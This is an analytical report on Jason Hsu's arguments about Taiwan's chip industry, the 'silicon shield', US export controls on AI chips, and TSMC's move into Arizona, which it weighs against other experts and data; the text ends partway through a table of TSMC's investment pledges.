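# Jason Hsu on Taiwan's Chips, the "Silicon Shield" and US–China Competition over AI Hardware

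## Who Jason Hsu is and how AI chips are made and controlled

Jason Hsu is a former member of Taiwan's parliament and now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Since 2022 he has argued in op-eds, talks and a policy memo that control over the most advanced computer chips affects Taiwan's survival and the balance of power between the United States and China. He writes about the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips deters a Chinese attack. He also writes about what Taiwan gains or loses when chip production moves to the United States, and how much export controls on AI chips can achieve. These arguments depend on facts about who makes the chips and who may sell them to whom, several of which changed during 2026.

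Hsu sat in the Legislative Yuan from 2016 to 2020 as a legislator-at-large, elected from the Kuomintang's party list rather than by a district. According to his Hudson Institute staff biography, *Jason Hsu*, he has also been an Edward Mason Fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and a visiting scholar at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, where he led a team designing a war game about a blockade of the Taiwan Strait. USCC's *Jason Hsu*, his witness biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds that the game dealt with "gray-zone" warfare, or pressure that stops short of open combat. In 2024 he advised the company Liquid AI. He was a visiting fellow at Hudson before taking his present post.

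Hsu's main texts and talks on chips are few. Two are op-eds published on the opinion site Project Syndicate, and his author page there, *Jason Hsu*, gives their dates.

- 15 December 2022: "What the World's Most Important Company Must Do", an op-ed on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's most advanced chips to other firms' designs.
- 12 April 2023: "How America Should Support Taiwan", an op-ed with the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh.
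- 22 September 2023: a panel in Washington, with a transcript in Brookings Institution's *Strengthening US Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience* (2023).
- December 2026: *Tools of Leverage: Preserving US and Allied Leadership in Semiconductor Equipment*, a Hudson report with Heberto Limas-Villers.

### From the design to the data centre

The H200 is a useful example because US chip policy towards China has centred on it since late 2025. It is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs it but owns no factory that could make it. American firms design the leading data-centre processors, though Taiwan also has chip designers, the largest of which is MediaTek.

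Nvidia sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC held a record 72.5 per cent of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea was second with 5.9 per cent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, was third with 5.4 per cent, according to 蘇 (2026) in the Taiwanese site Newtalk's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*.

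That 72.5 per cent needs some care. It is a share of revenue, it covers cheap chips as well as advanced ones, and it belongs to a company which also runs plants abroad, so it is only a rough stand-in for the island's share. The figure of about 92 per cent that circulates in debates on Taiwan measures something narrower: the island's part of world capacity for chips finer than 10 nanometres. It comes from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and describes 2019. Nobody should quote it as current. TSMC's own accounts do show where its business lies now. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned 79 per cent of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nanometres and below, with 3-nanometre chips alone at 33 per cent, as reported by 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. (The nanometre labels once referred to a physical dimension of the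 transistor. Today they are names for generations, and smaller means newer.)

A bare processor is no use for training an AI model because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory on a shared silicon base, close enough for thousands of parallel data connections. An H200 has six such stacks. Most of the memory comes from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron is the third supplier. Taiwanese companies also do most of the packaging, much of it at TSMC itself. A new fab elsewhere therefore doesn't remove the dependence on Taiwan if its chips have to go back there for packaging. Packaging and memory are also bottlenecks because supply of both has struggled to keep up with AI demand, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, cited in ABC News' *What to know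 about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

Manufacturers then mount the packaged processors on boards and assemble them into servers. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta lead this business too, though they build many of the machines in Mexico and elsewhere. Hudson Institute's event notice *US-Taiwan AI Cooperation and Challenges* (2025) attributes the world's most advanced AI servers to American software combined with Taiwanese manufacturing. The biggest buyers of these servers are American. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in the same ABC News article, and the agency expected that spending to rise by 75 per cent in 2026.

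### Why an advanced fab is hard to copy

A fab, or chip factory, builds up circuits on a silicon wafer in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, and then etches or deposits material where the pattern allows. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines. To produce EUV, the machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the process runs in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and Dutch export licensing has kept them out of China.

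Samsung buys the same machine but has only 5.9 per cent of the market, so the machine can't fully explain TSMC's lead. TSMC also has better yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work. If a chip has to pass through 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of chips survive to the end. If the success rate of each step rises to 99.99 per cent, about 90 per cent survive. Real defects don't fall so evenly, but tiny improvements across many steps still separate a profitable fab from a ruinous one. High yield is hard to achieve with AI processors because the main die of an H200 is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and a stray particle is more likely to hit a larger die.

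Engineers find those improvements by running many wafers and tracing what went wrong, so the company with the most orders learns fastest. It can also pay for the next generation of chips. One leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, and TSMC's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $27 billion, calculated from the revenue and margin that 박 reports. A rival starting today would have to buy equipment, train staff, find suppliers of chemicals and parts, and then sell worse chips at a loss for some years while it caught up. TSMC would keep advancing during that time. Its 2-nanometre process brought in its first revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to 蘇.

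### What the United States subsidises and what it forbids

The United States has intervened in this supply chain by paying companies to build at home and restricting what they may sell to China. The subsidies came first, through the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. It provided about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for building and equipping plants in the United States, along with a 25 per cent tax credit for such investment. Companies that take the grants must agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. TSMC's plants in Arizona are among the projects the Act helps fund.

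The export controls followed on 7 October 2022. They required companies to get a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and also covered machines and know-how for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, tightened them a year later. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme that would have sorted all countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards tighter controls since 2022, though one that has advanced "in fits and starts".

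On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Whether this was wise is disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse export licence applications for such chips, but it now judges them case by case if the chip falls below two limits. The first is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second; the H200's is 4,800. The second is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly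 15,800.

An exporter must also certify a good deal:

- Sales to China and Macau will not exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States.
- No American order will suffer a delay, and the exports will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
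- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

The promise about foundry capacity is mostly a promise about TSMC's production lines in Taiwan. It must be hard to make, since 蘇 reports that AI processors kept the 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full in the second quarter of 2026, and the H200 belongs to the 5/4-nanometre family. The relaxed policy also covers only exports from the United States, while shipments from anywhere else still face a presumption of refusal. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore go to the United States, incur a 25 per cent tariff on arrival and undergo testing before it can go back across the Pacific to a buyer a few hundred kilometres from where it was made.

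In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then Beijing was at least partly responsible. It wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, and it let in the first deliveries only in August, under its own import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, and that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, adds that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. The two figures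 are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips comes to $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or most of it was not part of the quarter's sales.

The newest rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came in the same week and took effect on 19 November 2026. Under a recent executive order, they use the term "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence". They are aimed mainly at rented computing power. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often use the same chip over the internet, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. Now anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based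 in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China, with an exception for American companies operating there. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so its rules can bind factories in Taiwan. Under that authority, foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip until they can show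 otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to do so for customers from certain countries.

Nvidia's most advanced processors remain off limits to China. Congress may go further. Bills in the Senate would let lawmakers review chip licences, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling equipment to Chinese chipmakers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

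Hsu's latest work also concerns equipment. In March 2025 he moderated a Hudson panel with representatives of TSMC, ASML, MediaTek and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, according to Hudson Institute's announcement. On 2 November 2026 he was a moderator at its conference on AI and national security. He is scheduled to moderate "Preserving American and Allied Leadership in Semiconductors", the launch event for *Tools of Leverage*, on 7 December 2026. Hudson lists Mario Palacios, Jonathan Hoganson and Paul Treadgold as speakers. Hoganson and Treadgold also sat on the 2025 panel, representing ASML and Tokyo Electron respectively.

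## How dependence on Taiwan's chips is supposed to deter war

Hsu made the deterrence argument in his December 2022 op-ed, "What the World's Most Important Company Must Do", which the Taipei Times reprinted. China had fired missiles near Taiwan and rehearsed a blockade that August, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. In October Washington had imposed broad controls on chip exports to China, and TSMC had just announced a second plant in Arizona.

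Hsu argues that China would cut off its own supply of advanced chips by attacking Taiwan. Chinese firms buy these chips from TSMC because China lacks the lithography machines to make its own, and Hsu put China's share of the company's revenue at 10 to 12 per cent. Beijing could not secure the supply by seizing the factories. Hsu cites Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, who had said that a war would destroy the fabs or leave them inoperable. Even an undamaged fab would soon stop without ASML's spare parts, imported chemicals and the engineers who run it. Liu's remark answers the fear that China would invade to capture TSMC, and Hsu extends it into a reason for China not to attack.

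He therefore argues that TSMC should pace its expansion abroad and keep its most advanced chips in Taiwan, because beyond some point diversification would remove the island's shield. He also advises Washington to be careful with export controls, because cutting China off entirely from advanced chips could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading".

That last phrase goes too far. China would still lose ships, soldiers and export markets, and would avoid only the loss of the chips. Hsu also tells TSMC to make "necessary sacrifices in its Chinese business", but each sacrifice reduces the dependence that he says protects Taiwan. He doesn't say how far that dependence can fall before it stops deterring China.

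### China's loss and America's stake

The op-ed describes both superpowers as dependent on Taiwan, but Chinese and American dependence would deter an attack in different ways. According to an article on the news site Domino Theory, written before the US election of November 2024, China might hold back for fear of losing its own chip supply, or because the United States and others need Taiwan's chips and could intervene to protect them.

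Hsu gives no numbers, so the ones in this reconstruction are invented to show the logic. Suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at 90 units. In a war it would lose 50 in casualties, equipment and trade, whatever happened to the chips, and another 15 from losing Taiwan's chips. It would lose 100 more if the United States intervened, which Beijing thinks is 50 per cent likely. Of that 50 per cent, 30 percentage points are for reasons unrelated to chips, and 20 are because the United States needs the fabs. The expected loss from attacking is then 50 + 15 + (0.5 × 100) = 115, which is more than 90, so Beijing doesn't attack.

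| Situation | China's chip loss | Chance of US intervention | Expected cost | Attack worth 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries depend on Taiwan | 15 | 50% | 115 | No |
| Export controls have ended China's supply | 0 | 50% | 100 | No |
| Onshoring has ended America's need | 15 | 30% | 95 | No |
| Both have happened | 0 | 30% | 80 | Yes |

On these numbers, deterrence holds under either policy alone but fails under both, which is a good reason to read Hsu's warnings about export controls and diversification together. The chips change Beijing's decision only if its valuation lies between 80 and 115. If it is higher, Beijing attacks despite the chips, and if it is lower, the other costs are enough to deter it. Most objections to the silicon shield amount to claiming that the real valuation lies outside this range or that one of the chip terms is close to zero.

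### How much Beijing would mind losing the chips

Hsu has raised some of the objections himself. On the Brookings Institution panel in September 2023, he said the red line between the United States and China was a formal declaration of Taiwanese independence, not chips. He called chips a "strategic signal" that affects how China views American and Taiwanese competitiveness.

This doesn't strictly contradict the op-ed. The shield adds to the losses an attack would bring, and a government can weigh those losses while also having a red line that would provoke it to attack. But it makes chips less important. If a declaration of independence raised the value of attacking from 90 to 150 in the example, the chips would no longer prevent an attack. Taiwan's restraint about its formal status would then protect it more than TSMC does.

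By 2024 Hsu had gone further, telling Domino Theory that the argument that China's need for Taiwan's chips deters an attack was more accurate in 2000, when the journalist Craig Addison first made it. At that time China wanted Taiwanese help to build a technology industry, and TSMC was eager to expand on the mainland. Since then US export controls have made TSMC's advanced chips harder for Chinese firms to get, and Beijing has spent heavily on making its own. Losing Taiwan's chips would still hurt China. According to the same article, Taiwan supplied about 36 per cent of China's imported chips, many of which the controls don't cover.

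In a 2023 interview quoted by Domino Theory, Liu said that semiconductors would neither lead China to invade Taiwan nor keep it from doing so. The argument in Hsu's op-ed depends on Liu's claim that the fabs would not survive a war, but Liu doesn't think it follows that the fabs prevent one.

Newer evidence mostly points the same way. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao argues that Beijing wants unification whether or not it brings any economic benefit. She adds that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. A ban would reduce what China could lose in a war, and because Beijing itself would have chosen this, American restraint in using export controls could do little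 to reverse it. It wouldn't show that China is preparing for war, since any country under export controls has reason to want its own supply.

Andrew Yeo, a Korea specialist, had described on the Brookings panel how that outcome could come about. In his worst case, controls would push China to build a complete chip industry of its own, leaving the United States and its allies with no leverage. He said he wasn't predicting this. His worry supports Hsu's 2022 warning, but it also suggests that the protection was always temporary if China could learn to do without Taiwan.

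### Whether the American stake helps Taiwan

So the argument now depends mainly on the United States, and Hsu's emphasis has moved there. Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries* (2025), an NPR report, quotes him as saying in March 2025, after TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, that "without U.S. security guarantees or commitments, there's no shield". His advice was nearly the same as in 2022, to make high-level chips in America for customers such as Apple and Nvidia and keep the newest generations in Taiwan. But his reason for keeping the best chips on the island had changed from preserving its shield to having bargaining leverage with Washington.

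Hsu has also had doubts about the label. He told Domino Theory that talk of a silicon shield did TSMC no good as a business because people now read every small move it makes as geopolitics. In the same interview he suggested that Taiwan use American demand for TSMC to negotiate a trade agreement, so he objected only to using chips as leverage too often. The shield came up again in January 2026 in *Chip Wars Revisited*, an episode of *Taiwan Frontlines*, a podcast from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank. Hsu co-hosted and the historian Chris Miller was the guest, so the episode isn't evidence of a further change in Hsu's view.

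Melanie Sisson, a Brookings fellow who studies US strategy, gave the most serious reason to doubt that American dependence helps. She argued at the 2023 panel that it gives China a way to pressure Washington. If Beijing hinted that it might close the strait, share prices would fall, and American companies waiting for chips might urge the White House to calm things down, perhaps at Taipei's expense. Sisson said that removing this vulnerability would take one tool away from China and let the United States deal with Taiwan on the substance of the relationship. If she is right, the 20 points that chips add to the chance of intervention in the numerical example could shrink or even become negative.

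If a war would ruin the fabs, as Liu claims, American forces that arrive after it starts can't save them. The need for chips therefore gives the US a strong reason to prevent a war, by arming Taiwan or making threats in advance, but a weaker reason to fight one. Beijing could reach the same conclusion, which would further weaken the deterrent.

Still, the American stake has grown a great deal since 2022, and Hsiao's case centres on this. She reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and that OpenAI went to TSMC for Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip. Shortages of labour and water, she argues, may keep the Arizona plants from making much difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage. She wants Washington to use its dependence to make a business case for stability in the strait, both at home and to Beijing.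 Hsu's Hudson colleagues Alexander Benard and David Feith argue similarly. Their *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* calls the island "the factory floor for U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

The best reply is that needing Taiwan's chips does not commit the United States to defending Taiwan. Hsiao shows that a war would be a disaster for American AI companies, but a president could accept that and still conclude that fighting a nuclear power would be worse.

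Lyle Goldstein hopes presidents will conclude exactly that. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, published in Asia Times in November, Goldstein (2026) welcomes TSMC's spending in Arizona, which he puts at $250 billion for ten plants. But he fears the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. He argues that guarding factories in Taiwan can't justify American military intervention.

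Goldstein is arguing about what the United States should do, but deterrence depends on what Beijing thinks the United States might do. He worries that the TSMC investment could help drag America into a war. If Chinese planners share that worry, the shield is working, despite the risk it creates for Americans. In his op-ed, Hsu feared that production abroad would reduce the reasons to defend Taiwan, but Goldstein thinks plants in Arizona could add to them. Goldstein may be right for now, since Arizona's wafers still go back to Taiwan for packaging, as Feith told a forum in Taipei in June, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (2026).

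Others think that chips matter little to the American decision either way. The Taipei Times opinion piece *There is no such thing as a “silicon shield”* (2025) argues that the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 because of the island's location. However, President Truman said in January 1950 that American forces would not intervene, and he changed course only when the Korean War began in June. But Taiwan had no chip industry then, and when Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, during a crisis over Chinese missile tests, TSMC was nine years old and far from indispensable. The United States plainly has other reasons to help, so the example assumes a 30 per cent chance of intervention before accounting for chips, though nobody knows how much difference chips make.

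### Blockades and cut cables

An invasion would wreck the fabs. A blockade might leave them standing, and Beijing could tighten or lift it at will, so the threat of losing the chips for good is a weaker deterrent to a blockade than to an invasion. Taiwan is still severely exposed, because without fuel the fabs would stop along with everything else. It imports more than 90 per cent of its energy, Hsu and Richard Chen, an admiral and former vice-minister of defence, wrote in The Strategist's *Keeping Taiwan connected* in September 2023.

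Hsu thinks a blockade is more likely than an invasion. Speaking at Yale in April 2024 alongside Chen, he said that Taiwan should stop worrying about an amphibious landing and put 95 per cent of its resources into resilience, energy and the will to fight, according to Yale Daily News' *Admiral Richard Chen talks Taiwanese blockade contingency plan*. Chen's reason for discounting a landing was that the west coast has few beaches suitable for a large one. Hsu added that Taiwan would need American operational support to keep up morale and force China to end a blockade. That support again depends on whether the United States is willing to act, but it would have a better reason to do so in a blockade than in an invasion, because there would still be working fabs to save.

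Hsu's team designed a blockade war game at Yale, but the Hudson Institute biography that mentions it gives no results. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran 26 games of its own. Its report *Lights Out?* concludes that China could inflict serious hardship, particularly through the energy supply, but that a blockade would be damaging and risky for Beijing because it could escalate into a large war. If that is right, a blockade is deterred mostly by the fear of escalation, and chips contribute only to the extent that they make an American response more likely.

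Hsu has written more about communications than about any other weakness. The 2023 article draws on a different war game, held in Taipei, which suggested that Taiwan would be particularly vulnerable to losing its internet links in a blockade. He and Chen warned against relying on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite service, because Musk has large business interests in China and had refused to activate coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. They wanted Taiwan to build its own system and said it would need 120 satellites. In January 2024 Hsu called a cutoff "our biggest vulnerability", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk appears as new vulnerability on Taiwan’s horizon* (2024).

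His fullest account is his 2 March 2026 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Hsu (2026), in *Part of Your World*, counts 24 undersea cables, 14 of them international and 10 between Taiwan's own islands. The chip industry uses the international cables to transfer design files, coordinate suppliers and oversee production in real time, so an attacker could disrupt TSMC without physically attacking a fab.

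Hsu told the commission that cutting as few as three clusters of cables near the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan, could in theory remove 99 per cent of the island's bandwidth, a result he called a "digital blockade". The figure deserves some caution because his footnote cites an article on a general-interest website, not an engineering study. A large loss is plausible, though. In December 2006 an earthquake off the south-west coast cut eight of eleven cables, and repairs took weeks. Taiwan has no repair ships of its own, and no ship could work safely in a war zone. According to Taipei Times (2026), Hsu told the hearing that cable cuts would be among the first moves before an invasion and a signal that escalation had begun.

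Satellites could replace only a small part of the lost capacity. The cables carry more than 100 terabits a second, so Hsu would reserve satellite links for the government, the armed forces and essential services such as banks. His estimate of how many satellites Taiwan needs had risen since 2023 from 120 to hundreds. Taiwan's space agency planned to launch six, starting in 2026.

Smaller acts of sabotage are even harder for the silicon shield to deter. In February 2023 a Chinese fishing boat and then a Chinese cargo ship cut the two cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands close to the mainland, within six days. About 14,000 people had slow internet for more than 50 days, on a backup link with roughly a quarter of the capacity they normally used. China called the cuts coincidences. Hsu doesn't believe it, but intent is difficult to prove, which is much of the method's appeal. The cuts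 put no fab at risk, so Beijing had no chips to lose, and Washington was never going to fight a war over slow internet in Matsu. Hsu asked Congress for measures that don't depend on anyone's need for Taiwan's chips: repair ships, surveillance of cable routes, sanctions on shipowners and a clear warning that systematic attacks on cables would have proportionate consequences.

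## Moving chip production to the United States

In December 2022, Hsu asked TSMC to pace its expansion abroad. Four months later, he and the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh went further, arguing in "How America Should Support Taiwan", which the Taipei Times reprinted, that American efforts to bring chipmaking home "could cripple Taiwan's economy at a critical time".

They argue that because chips cost more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan, TSMC must either charge its customers more or accept lower margins. Lower margins leave less money for research, and without heavy research spending TSMC could lose its technical lead. The world would then need Taiwan less, and the silicon shield would weaken. In his 2022 op-ed, Hsu warned of other places making the chips. Here the danger is that TSMC itself becomes a weaker company, which would hurt Taiwan even if Arizona produced few chips.

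Hsu and Hsieh also thought American officials' remarks about relying on Taiwanese chips undercut business confidence in the island. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had called her country's reliance "downright scary and untenable". Hsu and Hsieh wanted the United States to offer Taiwan a free-trade agreement and support its entry into regional trade pacts.

### A fab without its suppliers

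Hsu sounded different at the Brookings panel in September 2023. The moderator, Ryan Hass, asked him about a common fear in Taiwan that the United States would learn to make its own chips, "hollow out" the island's industry and then lose interest in defending it. Hsu said he didn't think the United States was hollowing out the industry, and he wanted TSMC's Arizona plant to succeed. The plant had run short of skilled labour and fallen behind schedule, and he worried that China would use these problems in disinformation before Taiwan's coming election, as proof that siding with Washington doesn't benefit Taiwan.

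Hsu now criticised Washington for onshoring too narrowly. The CHIPS Act paid mainly for foundries, whereas Taiwan had spent 40 years building what he called an ecosystem. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) counts more than 300 Taiwanese companies in chip design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing, and attributes much of the industry's efficiency to their proximity. A fab in Arizona has few such companies nearby. Hsu called packaging the weakest link, because a chip made in Arizona would have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, which "defeats the purpose" of making it in America.

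Hsu hoped for a second and third CHIPS Act to fill the gaps. He said Mexico might take some of the simpler packaging, but margins in that business are thin and companies would need tax incentives to move. He also said that 90 per cent of packaging and testing was in China. That figure is much too high. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put China's share of world capacity at 38 per cent in a 2021 study.

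Hsu said that every chip made in the United States would be "150% to 200% more expensive" than one made in Asia.

### What Arizona has achieved since

Taken literally, that means two and a half to three times the Asian cost, which is hard to believe given Hsu's own estimate that foundry margins are about 60 per cent or higher. At a 60 per cent margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $40 to make. By his figure, the same chip would cost $100 to $120 to make in Arizona, so TSMC would break even or lose money on it. Yet the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits by July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Subsidies and higher prices may have helped, but they would have had to cover a very large gap.

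Perhaps Hsu meant 150 to 200 per cent *of* the Asian cost. The lower end would then match costs at TSMC's older plant in Camas, Washington State, which were still 50 per cent above Taiwan's after 25 years. The 50 per cent figure comes from *How America's CHIPS Act hurts Taiwan*, a 2024 Jordan Times article by Hsieh and two Taiwanese chip experts, Burn Lin and Chintay Shih.

Estimates for Arizona itself are lower still. In July 2025 Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said that chips from TSMC's plant there cost her company more than 5 but less than 20 per cent extra. That is the price to AMD, and TSMC may have been absorbing part of the difference. But Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights had estimated that spring that processing a wafer cost TSMC less than 10 per cent more in Arizona, because most of the expense is machinery, which costs about the same anywhere. His estimate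 leaves out packaging and shipping to Taiwan. Even so, Hsu's figure looks badly wrong if read literally and too high even if read generously.

He had also doubted the plant's yields. The City of Phoenix reports that the first fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. The city is not a neutral source, but AMD has shipped millions of server processors containing Arizona-made chips, according to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026), and a fab with poor yields would struggle to supply that many. Hsieh, Lin and Shih had predicted that Phoenix would keep struggling because America has too few skilled workers. So far they have been wrong about the first fab, but they may still be right about later ones. TSMC had to fly in about a thousand engineers, as Chris Meserole of Brookings pointed out on the 2023 panel, and it can't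 do that for every new plant without leaving its fabs in Taiwan short of staff.

TSMC (2022) planned to start 3-nanometre production at its second Arizona fab in 2026. The company later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). Chen reports that the third fab should receive its machines from September 2027 and that site preparation for the fourth has begun.

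Hsu was right about packaging. In June 2026, Arizona's wafers, including those for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors, were still going back to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC had by then only started initial construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). It plans two, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that they will open by 2028, about five years after Hsu's warning. David Feith told the June forum in Taipei that production of circuit boards and older types of chip should move to the United States as well, the Taipei Times reported.

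The fear about research money has held up less well. TSMC's $265 billion commitment to Arizona equals about ten quarters of operating profit at the latest rate, and the company will spend it over many years. The AI boom has let TSMC build in both countries at once. At the same forum, the historian Chris Miller said that Taiwan's chip industry was doing better than ever and that anyone who believed it was being hollowed out had not been to Hsinchu or Tainan, two of its centres, in a long time. The problem Hsu and Hsieh described could still arise in a slump, when TSMC would have to cover the fixed costs of many American fabs with fewer orders.

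### The industry panel and the Hudson memo

Hsu's most detailed advice to Washington grew out of a panel he moderated at Hudson on 28 March 2025, a few weeks after TSMC had pledged another $100 billion. Three of the four guests ran their companies' relations with governments. In the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Building a Sustainable and Successful Semiconductor Ecosystem under the Trump Administration* (2025), Patrick Wilson of MediaTek recalls that when he worked in the Commerce Department during Trump's first term, he told his boss that TSMC would probably not come to the United States because the country trained too few engineers and its taxes, regulations and lawsuits put companies off. Peter Cleveland of TSMC called the United States "an ideal location" for expansion but said Taiwan remained the company's home. Jonathan Hoganson of ASML thought the CHIPS Act had lacked a comprehensive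 plan. He said Washington had never settled how much advanced production, older production and packaging it wanted, which was close to Hsu's complaint in 2023.

Hudson Institute's memo *Five Ways to Bolster the US Semiconductor Ecosystem Under the Trump Administration* followed that spring. Hsu starts from Hoganson's call for a comprehensive plan and ends with a test Wilson had proposed on the panel, which is whether a policy makes innovation in the United States more or less likely.

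Hsu asks Congress to renew the CHIPS Act's tax credit and extend it to research and development. He argues that companies plan fabs over many years and need to know that public support will last. To make the case for public research, he cites a claim by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for such spending, that each federal dollar spent on chip research adds $16.50 to gross domestic product. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25 to 35 per cent, but it did not provide the lasting support Hsu wanted, because companies still had to start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify.

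Hsu wants clearer export controls and tariffs, stronger protection of intellectual property and lighter environmental permitting. On permitting, he cites TSMC's third Arizona fab, which was announced in April 2024 and was still waiting for an air permit from the Environmental Protection Agency a year later.

Hsu's figures make his case for an American talent shortage look stronger than it is. He writes that electrical engineering degrees awarded to American citizens grew by 18.2 per cent between 1997 and 2020, while the industry has grown by more than 350 per cent since 2003. But the periods differ, growth in the industry's size doesn't measure growth in its workforce, and the degree count excludes foreign graduates, on whom American chip firms rely heavily. The shortage is still real. Hsu recommends copying Taiwan's National Semiconductor Institute, a consortium of six universities that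 industry and government fund together, which admitted 483 master's students and 80 doctoral students in 2022. TSMC expects its Arizona site to employ 18,000 people. Even if only a tenth of them needed an advanced degree, a programme of that size would take more than three years to train them.

The memo's section on energy gives little detail. Hsu notes that chips and data centres will need far more electricity and asks Congress to explore incentives for new technology, without naming any. His last recommendation is to take a long view. The memo doesn't mention the silicon shield or packaging, which in 2023 he identified as the weakest link.

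### TSMC's pledges and Washington's demands

| Date | TSMC's total for Arizona | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 2 fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 3 fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 6 fabs, 2 packaging plants, a research centre |
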